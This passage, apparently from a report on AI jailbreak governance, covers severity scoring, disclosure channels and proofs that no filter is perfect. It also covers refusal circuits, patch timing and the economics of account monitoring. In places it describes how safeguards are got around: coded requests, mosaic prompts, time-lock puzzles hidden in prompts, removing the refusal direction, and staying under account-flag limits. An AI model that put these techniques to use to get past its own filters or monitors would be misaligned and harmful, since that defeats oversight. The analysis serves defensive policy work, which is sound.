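Both jailbreak schemes follow CVSS in scoring ease and damage separately, then combining them into one rating that different companies can use. They also score how easily an attacker could discover the technique, which the basic CVSS score leaves out. The Forum stresses that a score of zero means companies should handle the jailbreak under their ordinary policies, not that it is harmless.

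Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that the new scales could repeat a known fault of CVSS, whose base score ignores where a company uses the affected software. Neither Anthropic's four axes nor the Forum's four scores distinguish a customer-service chatbot from a model that can change a company's servers, although the same jailbreak would be much more dangerous on the second.

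Resilient Cyber also argues that AI companies should not own the scale used to rate flaws in their products, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project and so has a stake in the suggestion, but AI companies do have a conflict of interest when they control how their own flaws are rated.

A third scheme measures something else. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, uses its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) to rate the hundreds of reports it receives each month, according to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*. In the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak works on three of five companies' models, on seven of ten models overall and on two of three forbidden subjects, and its answers have an average quality of 80%. The calculation gives each of these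 a weight:

score = 10 × (0.25 × 3/5 + 0.15 × 7/10 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 4/5) = 6.95

None of the four numbers depends on whether the answers are available elsewhere. A jailbreak that worked on every company's model but revealed only textbook material could score close to 10 on 0DIN's scale and zero on the other two. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding weaknesses that many models share, while the other two are better for deciding how urgent a repair is.

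### Reporting a jailbreak

People who find jailbreaks often have no way to report them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies paid for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only through bounty programmes that researchers had to apply to join.

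Participants also had to sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's prohibited them from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak worked on both companies' models, a researcher who reported it to one could not be sure they were allowed to tell the other.

The main argument for secrecy is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy without an end date. Some secrecy may be justified even after a repair, because a detailed description could help attackers find a variant that still works. But a company that runs its own chatbot has less need for secrecy than a software vendor, because it can update the chatbot for every user at once instead of waiting for customers to install a patch.

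Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers also want to protect their reputations and avoid creating records that could be used against them in court. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 of the second incentive, but offer no direct evidence that a company has ignored a report for that reason. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

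After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anthropic does not pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The company also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that jailbreaks involving biological weapons can be at least as dangerous, so they attribute the greater openness about cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure.

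Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google said this was because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Google relied instead on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain the technique behind it. SpaceXAI directed reports to an email address. When Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automatic reply.

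Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the finder could publish a general account and receive a reward. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model and how long fixes took.

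Parts of a clearing house for jailbreaks already exist. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information, and in July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. But developers don't have to respond to those reports. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals would try to steal.

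In June, an independent reviewer that both sides had already accepted might have helped by trying Amazon's technique on weaker models and reporting the result to both. The reviewer would have had to work quickly, because the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while the full review of Amazon's report took about two weeks. Anthropic did commission an outside review from Moussouris, but an official told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn notes that choosing her may have made the dispute worse.

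## 1984 to 2026: proofs that no filter can be perfect

During the dispute over Fable 5, US officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no virus detector can be perfect, and since 2023 several have tried to prove the same about the filters around language models. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind about AI agents. The proofs rest on very different assumptions, and none can be used to calculate how many attacks a filter will miss.

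### A program that does the opposite

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) repeats the proof and reports experiments in which his virus gained full control of a Unix system in under an hour in all five attempts. His definition of a virus covers any program that copies itself into other programs, even if the copies are altered or the program does no harm.

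The proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector, D, exists. D always finishes and correctly classifies any program as "virus" or "not a virus". Since D is a program, a programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program, P. When P runs, it uses D to examine P. P then stops if D returns "virus" and infects another program if D returns "not a virus".

| D's answer about P | What P does | D's mistake |
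|---|---|---|
| Virus | Stops | False positive |
| Not a virus | Infects another program | Missed virus |
| No answer | Waits forever | D never finishes |

D is wrong whatever it answers, and the same argument works for any other detector, so no detector can be perfect. Alan Turing had used similar reasoning in the 1930s to show that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop.

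Cohen proved that no detector can classify every possible program correctly. The program that defeats a given detector has to be built around that detector, and another detector may classify it correctly. The proof applies equally to a scanner that misses half of all real viruses and one that misses one in a million.

Cohen extended the result to detection by behaviour. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input. To detect this in advance, a monitor would have to classify the input by its appearance, which is the original problem. If the monitor waited to see what the compiler did, the infection might already have happened.

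Cohen still saw a use for detection. He wrote that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, and that any particular detector can be evaded by some virus. His example was a detector that looks for the line "1234567" at the start of a file, which a virus can evade by leaving out the 7. He suggested accepting some false positives and some missed viruses to catch a large number. He also warned that an attacker who knew a detector's threshold could stay below it, as Wagner and Soto later did. The only policy he considered provably safe was isolation, with no sharing between users.

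### A virus that no detector can catch without error

Cohen's proof left open whether an analyst with a sample of a virus could always write a perfect detector for that one virus. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proved that this is sometimes impossible.

Their virus is an extreme form of polymorphic virus. Each copy contains a replaceable section that examines the whole copy and returns yes or no. If the result is yes, the copy stops. If it is no, the copy spreads and puts a randomly generated program into the replaceable section of the new copy. Any program can turn up there, including any detector. A copy that contains detector D does the opposite of what D predicts, just as P did in Cohen's proof.

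Cohen had shown that every detector gets at least one virus wrong. Chess and White showed the stronger result that one particular virus is gotten wrong by every detector, even if the detector's developer has analysed that virus completely. This is still true if the detector is allowed to mistake other viruses for this one, because it must still avoid flagging programs that contain no virus.

A scanner could catch every copy that spreads by flagging all programs built in this way. It would also flag some that stop without spreading, which count as false positives. Chess and White point out that no user would mind, because such programs are so closely related to the virus. They expected their proof to have little immediate effect on real virus detection. Like Cohen's proof, it was mainly useful for ruling out claims such as a company's that it can detect all possible viruses.

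Chess and White describe acceptable detection as catching every working copy of a virus, and preferably some minor variants, while flagging very few of the harmless programs that people actually have. This is much easier than judging every possible program. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise argues for redefining the problem and looking for methods that work well in practice.

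For this reason, antivirus software remained useful for decades after Cohen's proof. Virus writers could easily defeat signatures with mutation engines, so they didn't need a program that consulted the scanner and did the opposite of what it predicted.

### Judging what an answer means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of reasoning to language models. A developer may want a filter to block any program a model writes that would act as malware. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can always decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter that tries to judge every program by its behaviour will therefore sometimes be wrong or fail to finish.

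The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models and computers have limits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It also doesn't directly cover the ordinary prose that makes up much of a chatbot's output.

If texts have a maximum length, a perfect filter is possible in principle, because it could be a list of every possible text with the right verdict for each. For real systems, the obstacle is the amount of work. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^50 different ten-token texts, so nobody could ever write the list.

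Glukhov and colleagues' second proof does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the user can teach the model any code and decode the answer, and that the filter sees only the answer. When the theatre's chatbot calls each character by the name of a fruit, such a filter can't determine whether "It was the pear" refers to a murderer or a dessert. Because the user could have chosen any code, any answer might be a forbidden one in disguise, and the filter would have to block everything to be sure of stopping forbidden answers.

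Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof doesn't cover filters that also see the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one of these. Real models make mistakes when they use codes, as Claude Opus 4 did with disguised science questions, so an attacker may get a worse answer.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them into something harmful. Each function in a ransomware program, for example, may have an innocent use. Even a filter that judges every piece correctly can let the user assemble the whole.

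Even if a filter permits only two answers, such as yes and no, a user can still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model follows the user's instructions accurately and no other filter blocks them. Three answers are enough to identify one of eight suspects in the theatre's play. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 answers, giving a developer who monitored accounts many chances to notice.

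The user also has to know how the pieces fit together. A chatbot that can write single letters can supply every letter of a secret, but only someone who already knows the secret can put them in the right order. Other mosaics are more practical, such as the split questions that sometimes got past all eight defences in Chu and colleagues' tests.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by monitoring users and limiting who can use a model and which tools and data it can reach. They also consider allowing only requests and answers from an approved list. The developer could then check every combination in principle, though this might take unreasonable resources, and the model would be little more than a lookup table. Like Cohen's isolation, this approach provides certainty but removes most of the system's usefulness.

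### A filter with less computing power than the model

A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects, and cryptographers have shown how an attacker might exploit the difference. The main proof is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* brought this work to a wider audience in December 2025.

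The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Locking a message is quick, but unlocking it takes many calculations that a computer has to do one after another, so using more computers doesn't help. Suppose, with invented figures, that unlocking a message takes 100 million steps. A filter limited to one million steps per prompt can't unlock the message, but a model that can run a billion steps can.

Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary, so a filter can't catch it just by blocking anything that looks like a puzzle. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can reliably tell these prompts from innocent ones.

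The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but have not proved. The filter can test the model's responses to prompts but can't see inside the model. It also has to let most innocent prompts through, and those prompts have to be varied enough to hide a message in.

The proof shows only that some models can't be protected in this way. Ball and colleagues construct a model that checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message inside. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that Claude or ChatGPT would do the same, so "always" in Quanta Magazine's headline overstates the theorem.

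Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a type of flaw that had once seemed theoretical. This example is a good reason to take the proof seriously, but many other theoretical weaknesses may never have led to an attack.

Quanta Magazine also describes a practical test from October 2025, in which researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a simple disguise that the models could decode but the filters could not. This shows that filters in real products were less capable than the models they protected. Developers can train a filter to recognise a simple disguise, but no training would let a fast filter open a sufficiently slow time-lock puzzle.

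Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. Here they assume that harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. The result is less relevant to plainly written instructions for a weapon, which a filter can read as easily as the attacker can.

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, and that external filters alone can't make it safe. Their proof doesn't cover detectors that read a model's internal state. The main model has to decode a hidden request before acting on it, so a detector such as Anthropic's might recognise the request at that point without having to decode it itself. Experiments would need to test whether it does.

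### From Gödel's theorem to a blocked prompt

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes the broadest claim. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, whatever the model. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In June, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof and advised developers to stop treating AI security as something they could finish.

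In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules, if free of contradictions, can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits usually takes a program about as long as the digits. Chaitin showed that for any such set of rules there is a length n beyond which the rules can't prove that any particular text needs a program longer than n, although infinitely many texts do.

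To see why, suppose the rules could prove that some text can only be printed by a program of more than 1,000,000 bits. A search program could go through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, then print the text. It would need 20 bits to store the number 1,000,000 and perhaps 10,000 bits for its fixed instructions. A program of 10,020 bits would then print a text that was proved to need more than 1,000,000, which is a contradiction.

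Vassilev applies this argument to the prompts that a set of guardrails blocks. For some of them, no checker can prove that the shortest program that prints the prompt is longer than n. He concludes that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through.

This last step is unsound. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails stop it. The prompt in the proof is even one that the guardrails already block.

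As a counterexample, suppose the theatre's chatbot blocks every question except 50, for which the staff have written harmless answers. If questions can be of any length, it blocks infinitely many, so Vassilev's theorem applies. For some of the blocked questions, statements about program length will be unprovable, but none of them will get the chatbot to reveal the murderer.

Such a chatbot would be of little use, and Vassilev may be right that every useful filter has gaps. But to prove that, he would have to specify what a useful filter must let through, as Ball and colleagues do.

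Vassilev's separate proof for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a further problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. The proof treats this case as satisfying the theorem because no checker can verify a false statement, but the theorem is supposed to produce a true statement that no checker can verify.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the comparison more carefully, presenting Gödel's theorems as a historical analogy and making clear that its own results don't follow from them.

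Other evidence supports Vassilev's conclusion better than his proof does. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of the defences they tested, and Vassilev lists many ways to hide a harmful request in ambiguous language. Experiments can also show that one filter is much harder to beat than another, which a proof that all filters are imperfect can't do.

### What an attack costs

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his theorem. He recommends that developers constantly search for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources.

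If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will spend on average:

expected cost = c / s

Suppose each jailbreak attempt costs $2. If a filter lets one in 50 attempts through, a successful jailbreak costs $100 on average. If it lets one in 50,000 through, a successful jailbreak costs $100,000. Both filters are imperfect, but most people couldn't afford to get past the second.

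Some attackers will still be lucky. Someone with $10,000 can make 5,000 attempts against the stronger filter, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.095, or just under 10%

People can also share jailbreaks. If 1,000 people use one that cost $100,000 to find, the cost is only $100 each. The developer can limit this by repairing the model quickly. If a criminal earns $5,000 a day from a jailbreak that cost $100,000, recovering the money takes 20 days, so a repair within a week turns the search into a loss, provided that it also blocks cheap variants. Jailbreak patching can therefore be worthwhile even if the supply of jailbreaks never runs out, as Rescorla feared might be true of software flaws.

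This calculation works best for criminals who want a profit. Somebody who wants instructions for a biological weapon may need a jailbreak only once and may not care about losing money. A government may be able to spend far more than $100,000. Vassilev notes that finding and using unknown flaws in ordinary software has often required the resources of a state. Some of the most dangerous attackers may therefore be able to afford to beat a defence that is too expensive for most criminals to beat.

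The cost of an attempt can also fall without any change to the filter. If better attack programs reduce that cost from $2 to two cents, the average cost of a jailbreak falls from $100,000 to $1,000. To bring the average back to $100,000, the developer would have to make successful attempts 100 times rarer.

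## How refusal differs from a scanner and from a program with a bug

Language models differ from virus scanners and ordinary programs in ways that partly determine how hard a jailbreak is to find and how long it stays useful. Some of these differences help developers, and others help attackers.

### Where the fault is

Unlike the online shop, a language model has no missing line of code for a programmer to find. But refusal is more concentrated inside a model than this suggests.

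Much of the research starts from a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. They compared a model's internal state on requests it refused with its state on requests it answered, and found that a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers the model computes, controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

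*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced the refusal signal through one model. Of 260,956 possible connections between the model's parts, 699 (about 0.3%) were enough to rebuild the signal almost completely. In a separate test, disabling the 3,000 connections that scored highest for importance cut the model's refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. Disabling random sets of connections barely changed its tendency to refuse.

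Refusal may also be a fairly small addition to what the model already knows. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3, an open model whose developer also published versions from earlier stages of training. The model's representation of right and wrong formed during its main training on text and survived the later safety training. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the earlier versions, so safety training had mostly created it. Removing this direction cut refusals from 25% to zero in the test and hardly changed the model's moral judgements.

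In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal that a request was harmful, and much less to the rest of the model's moral knowledge. That finding comes from 42 pairs of requests and doesn't hold for every model. Llama's refusals depended on broader moral content, and GPT-OSS reasons step by step before answering, which could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

Other studies found more than one mechanism for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered reasons for refusing such as danger, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50%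 of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports evidence of two separate refusal circuits in the small model Gemma-2-9B. Disabling part of one circuit late in the model's processing changed the wording from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which the refusal took shape over several tokens of the answer. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal at one early layer, the effect faded within about two layers, but sustaining the same signal while the model wrote its answer produced a refusal.

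So refusal is neither a single switch nor spread evenly through the whole model. These experiments need access to a model's internal numbers, and most used small open models, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

Even a precise map of refusal would be less useful than the location of a software bug. In the online shop, finding where the check is missing also shows the developer where to add it. The refusal direction already works, and a jailbreak is a request that doesn't activate it. A developer could strengthen the direction, but Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of their 11 directions made the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

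Somebody who wants to remove refusal altogether doesn't have this problem, so the discovery helps attackers who have their own copy of the model more than it helps developers. It may help the developer of a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's computers. *Minionese* cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A detector that reads this signal could catch some jailbreaks that the model doesn't refuse.

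### How long a repair takes

Google and the critics of its reporting policy disagree about how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a Google bounty programme for AI flaws. They said reports of harmful content should go through the feedback buttons instead, because the buttons record the model version and context that Google's staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

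The same announcement introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the root cause of an ordinary software flaw and writes a patch. Other agents review the patch before a person approves it. Google was already automating software repairs while describing fixing harmful answers as long-term work.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written about a year earlier, describes some practical difficulties. Staff couldn't always reproduce a reported fault, even with a clear video, because it might disappear and return as the model's training changed. They also struggled to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same, which matters in a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully fixing them might not be feasible.

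Google adds that a fault may appear only about once in a hundred tries, which also makes it hard to check a repair. If the fault still occurs in 1% of tries, the number of clean tries needed to rule it out with 95% confidence is:

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

The tester needs about 3,000 tries without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But the online shop's programmer can see whether the check works by requesting a stranger's order once on each page.

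Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiment with retrained classifiers supports them, as does FAR.AI's finding that some companies' models already resist techniques that still work on others. Anthropic takes a position in between. It considers software flaws generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But it also updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques.

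The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. Retraining a separate classifier is quick. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the suspension, well within the 90 days that Project Zero gives software vendors. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe the slower work of changing what the main model has learned. Anthropic allows for such slow repairs in its draft severity scale.

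Figures from the bounty company 0DIN show how repairs can build up from one release to the next. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many previously known jailbreaks worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The number fell by 30% and then by 88%.

These are 0DIN's own counts, and 11 is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut 0DIN's testing short. The larger fall came with a model whose classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests. That fall fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that developers can stop known techniques quickly if they are willing to install strong classifiers. It doesn't refute Google's view that the underlying weakness takes much longer to remove, because the 11 that still worked were also known before Fable 5 came out.

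Developers therefore have the advantage over someone who reuses a reported technique, and they may be able to block that technique sooner than a software vendor could patch a flaw. Someone who can find new techniques benefits because work on the model itself is slower.

### Who receives the repair

When a developer updates a hosted model, everyone gets the new version at once, while a software patch can take months to reach every machine. For example, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, and users didn't have to install anything. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions that went to a weaker model by about 85%.

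Attackers can also study a software patch to learn where to look on machines that don't have it yet. They can compare a chatbot's replies before and after a repair, but they can't use what they learn against customers still running the old version, because the repair reaches every user at once. A bad update also reaches everyone, although the developer can usually withdraw it just as quickly.

None of this applies to a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't recall or change the copies people already have.

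Old copies of ordinary software are also hard to replace, but the owner of an unpatched computer is usually the person at risk and has a reason to install the patch. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a crime has a strong reason to avoid patching it, and can also run the model without safety classifiers. According to Reblitz-Richardson, freely available software now removes the refusal direction automatically, so even the safety training in the weights may not last.

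Safety training still matters to people who run open models for honest purposes. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tests found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Instructions hidden in outside material took control of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that a company running an open model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". Such a company is the potential victim of an attack and would want a patch, as a computer's owner would.

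Open models also make patching a hosted model less useful to its developer, because a person who is refused can use an open model instead. As a made-up example, suppose an attack takes a criminal 100 hours without AI, 40 hours with the best model that will help, and 10 hours with a jailbroken hosted model. Blocking the jailbreak adds 30 hours to the attack, not 90. If someone then releases an open model that cuts the work to 15 hours, the same patch adds only five hours.

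Quick patch delivery therefore favours the developer of a hosted model, but only while that model can do something dangerous that unprotected models can't. Attackers have the advantage against a published model from the day its weights come out.

### Who can see the attempts

Virus writers could test their work in private, but someone attacking a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer.

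An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. If each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9999^n. This reaches 50% when:

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 6,930

Suppose the developer's classifiers flag 5% of the attempts, and the developer closes an account at its third flag. One attempt in 20 produces a flag, so an account lasts an average of:

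3 / 0.05 = 60 attempts

The attacker therefore needs about 116 accounts (6,930 / 60) for an even chance of success. That number would rise to about 1,155 if the classifiers flagged half of the attempts and fall to about 12 if they flagged only 0.5%.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that participants in Anthropic's tests made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours, or about 116 an hour, without finding a universal jailbreak. At that pace, one person would need about 60 hours to make the 6,930 attempts in such a search. With the account limit, they would also have to open a new account roughly every half hour.

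The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, but real attackers learn from the replies. CNAS describes a February 2026 method that let the UK's AI Security Institute improve its attacks using only the target system's responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

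Learning can reduce the number of attempts considerably. If the chance of success in the example doubles after every 1,000 attempts, the first 3,000 attempts produce an average of:

1,000 × (0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0004) = 0.7 successes

That gives about a 50% chance of at least one success, so the attacker needs 50 accounts instead of 116. An attacker can reduce that number further by practising on a downloaded model first, since the hosted model's developer doesn't see those attempts.

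The example also assumes that each attempt has the same 5% chance of producing a flag. In practice, a classifier that recognises one version of a disguise will probably recognise the next. One attacker may lose an account after three attempts, while another with a better disguise gets no flags at all. The second attacker is also more likely to succeed, because in many systems the same classifier raises flags and blocks answers.

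The accounts are not independent either. If 116 accounts send similar prompts or share a payment card, the developer may find the rest after closing the first few. An attacker who buys stolen accounts with a history of ordinary use is harder to find.

Strict limits would also affect honest users. Suppose a customer makes 20 harmless requests a day and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of them, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest tested system refused. The customer would receive a third flag after an average of 6,000 requests, or 300 days. If a developer with a million such customers closed accounts at the third flag, it would eventually close about 3,300 honest users' accounts a day.

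Letting flags expire after a week solves most of this problem. The customer makes 140 requests in a week, and the chance that three or more are flagged is about one in 18,000. An attacker making 116 attempts an hour would still reach three flags quickly, but one who works slowly could stay below the limit for much longer.

Monitoring also requires the developer to keep some record of what users do, which business customers may not want. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it announced a system that would store this data on cloud servers the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without Anthropic retaining their data. The classifiers can still block individual requests, but a search that stretches over many conversations may be harder to recognise.

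Honest testers have to make themselves visible as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections companies offer people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A researcher who fears losing an account or facing legal action may not look for jailbreaks. Closing accounts automatically could therefore deprive a developer of some of the reports it needs to make repairs.

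Overall, developers have an advantage because they can see attackers' attempts. Antivirus companies gained some of the same advantage once their scanners began sending suspicious files to central servers. But seeing attempts helps developers only against attackers who need many tries on the hosted model, and better attack methods and better open models both reduce the number needed.

### What makes an answer harmful

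Malware does damage by acting on a machine, for example by locking the owner's files. An antivirus company can watch for such actions in a sandbox without knowing who wrote the program. Most malware does things that hardly any owner would want.

A chatbot's answer is information, which has no effect until somebody uses it. If a user asks how burglars open a certain lock, the same answer may help a burglar break in or a homeowner choose a better lock.

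Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounties partly because a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the largest reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Those attacks clearly intrude on someone, but a user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets the answer they wanted, and any victim is outside the conversation.

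Intent matters especially in computer security, because professionals attack their customers' systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic writes that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It therefore planned to block these requests to Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, point out that identical wording can't reveal different intentions. The 95 people they surveyed disagreed about whether a model should answer ambiguous everyday requests.

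Even a better classifier can't tell defenders from attackers if it sees only the text and both send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people send that request, 990 to protect a computer and ten to break into one. The developer can answer all of them and help ten attackers, or block all of them and turn away 990 defenders. The developer can also give everyone a partial answer, such as how to recognise an attack but not how to carry one out, though some defenders will need the rest.

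Knowing more about the users can help. Suppose the developer verifies 900 of the 990 defenders and mistakenly approves one of the ten attackers. If it answers those 901 people and refuses the other 99, it helps one attacker, whereas answering everyone would help ten. It also turns away 90 defenders, whereas refusing everyone would turn away 990. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to trusted organisations, and with Fable 5.1 it set up an access programme for biology in partnership with the US government.

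Such programmes favour people whose employer or university can vouch for them. A student who has taught herself computer security may be among the 90. Criminals can steal an approved person's account, or ask for the harmless parts of an attack separately and combine them.

Because harm depends on context, developers can also change what their classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because the company now allows the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. This change in policy would also turn some former jailbreaks into permitted uses without changing what the model can do. An antivirus company has much less freedom to do this, since it can't reduce its false positives by reclassifying ransomware as acceptable.

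In this respect attackers have the advantage over any defence that judges only the text of a request. The difference from malware is smaller when a model works as an agent and runs commands, because the developer can observe what it does to a machine. But an agent that tests a company's network with permission may run the same commands as one that is breaking in.
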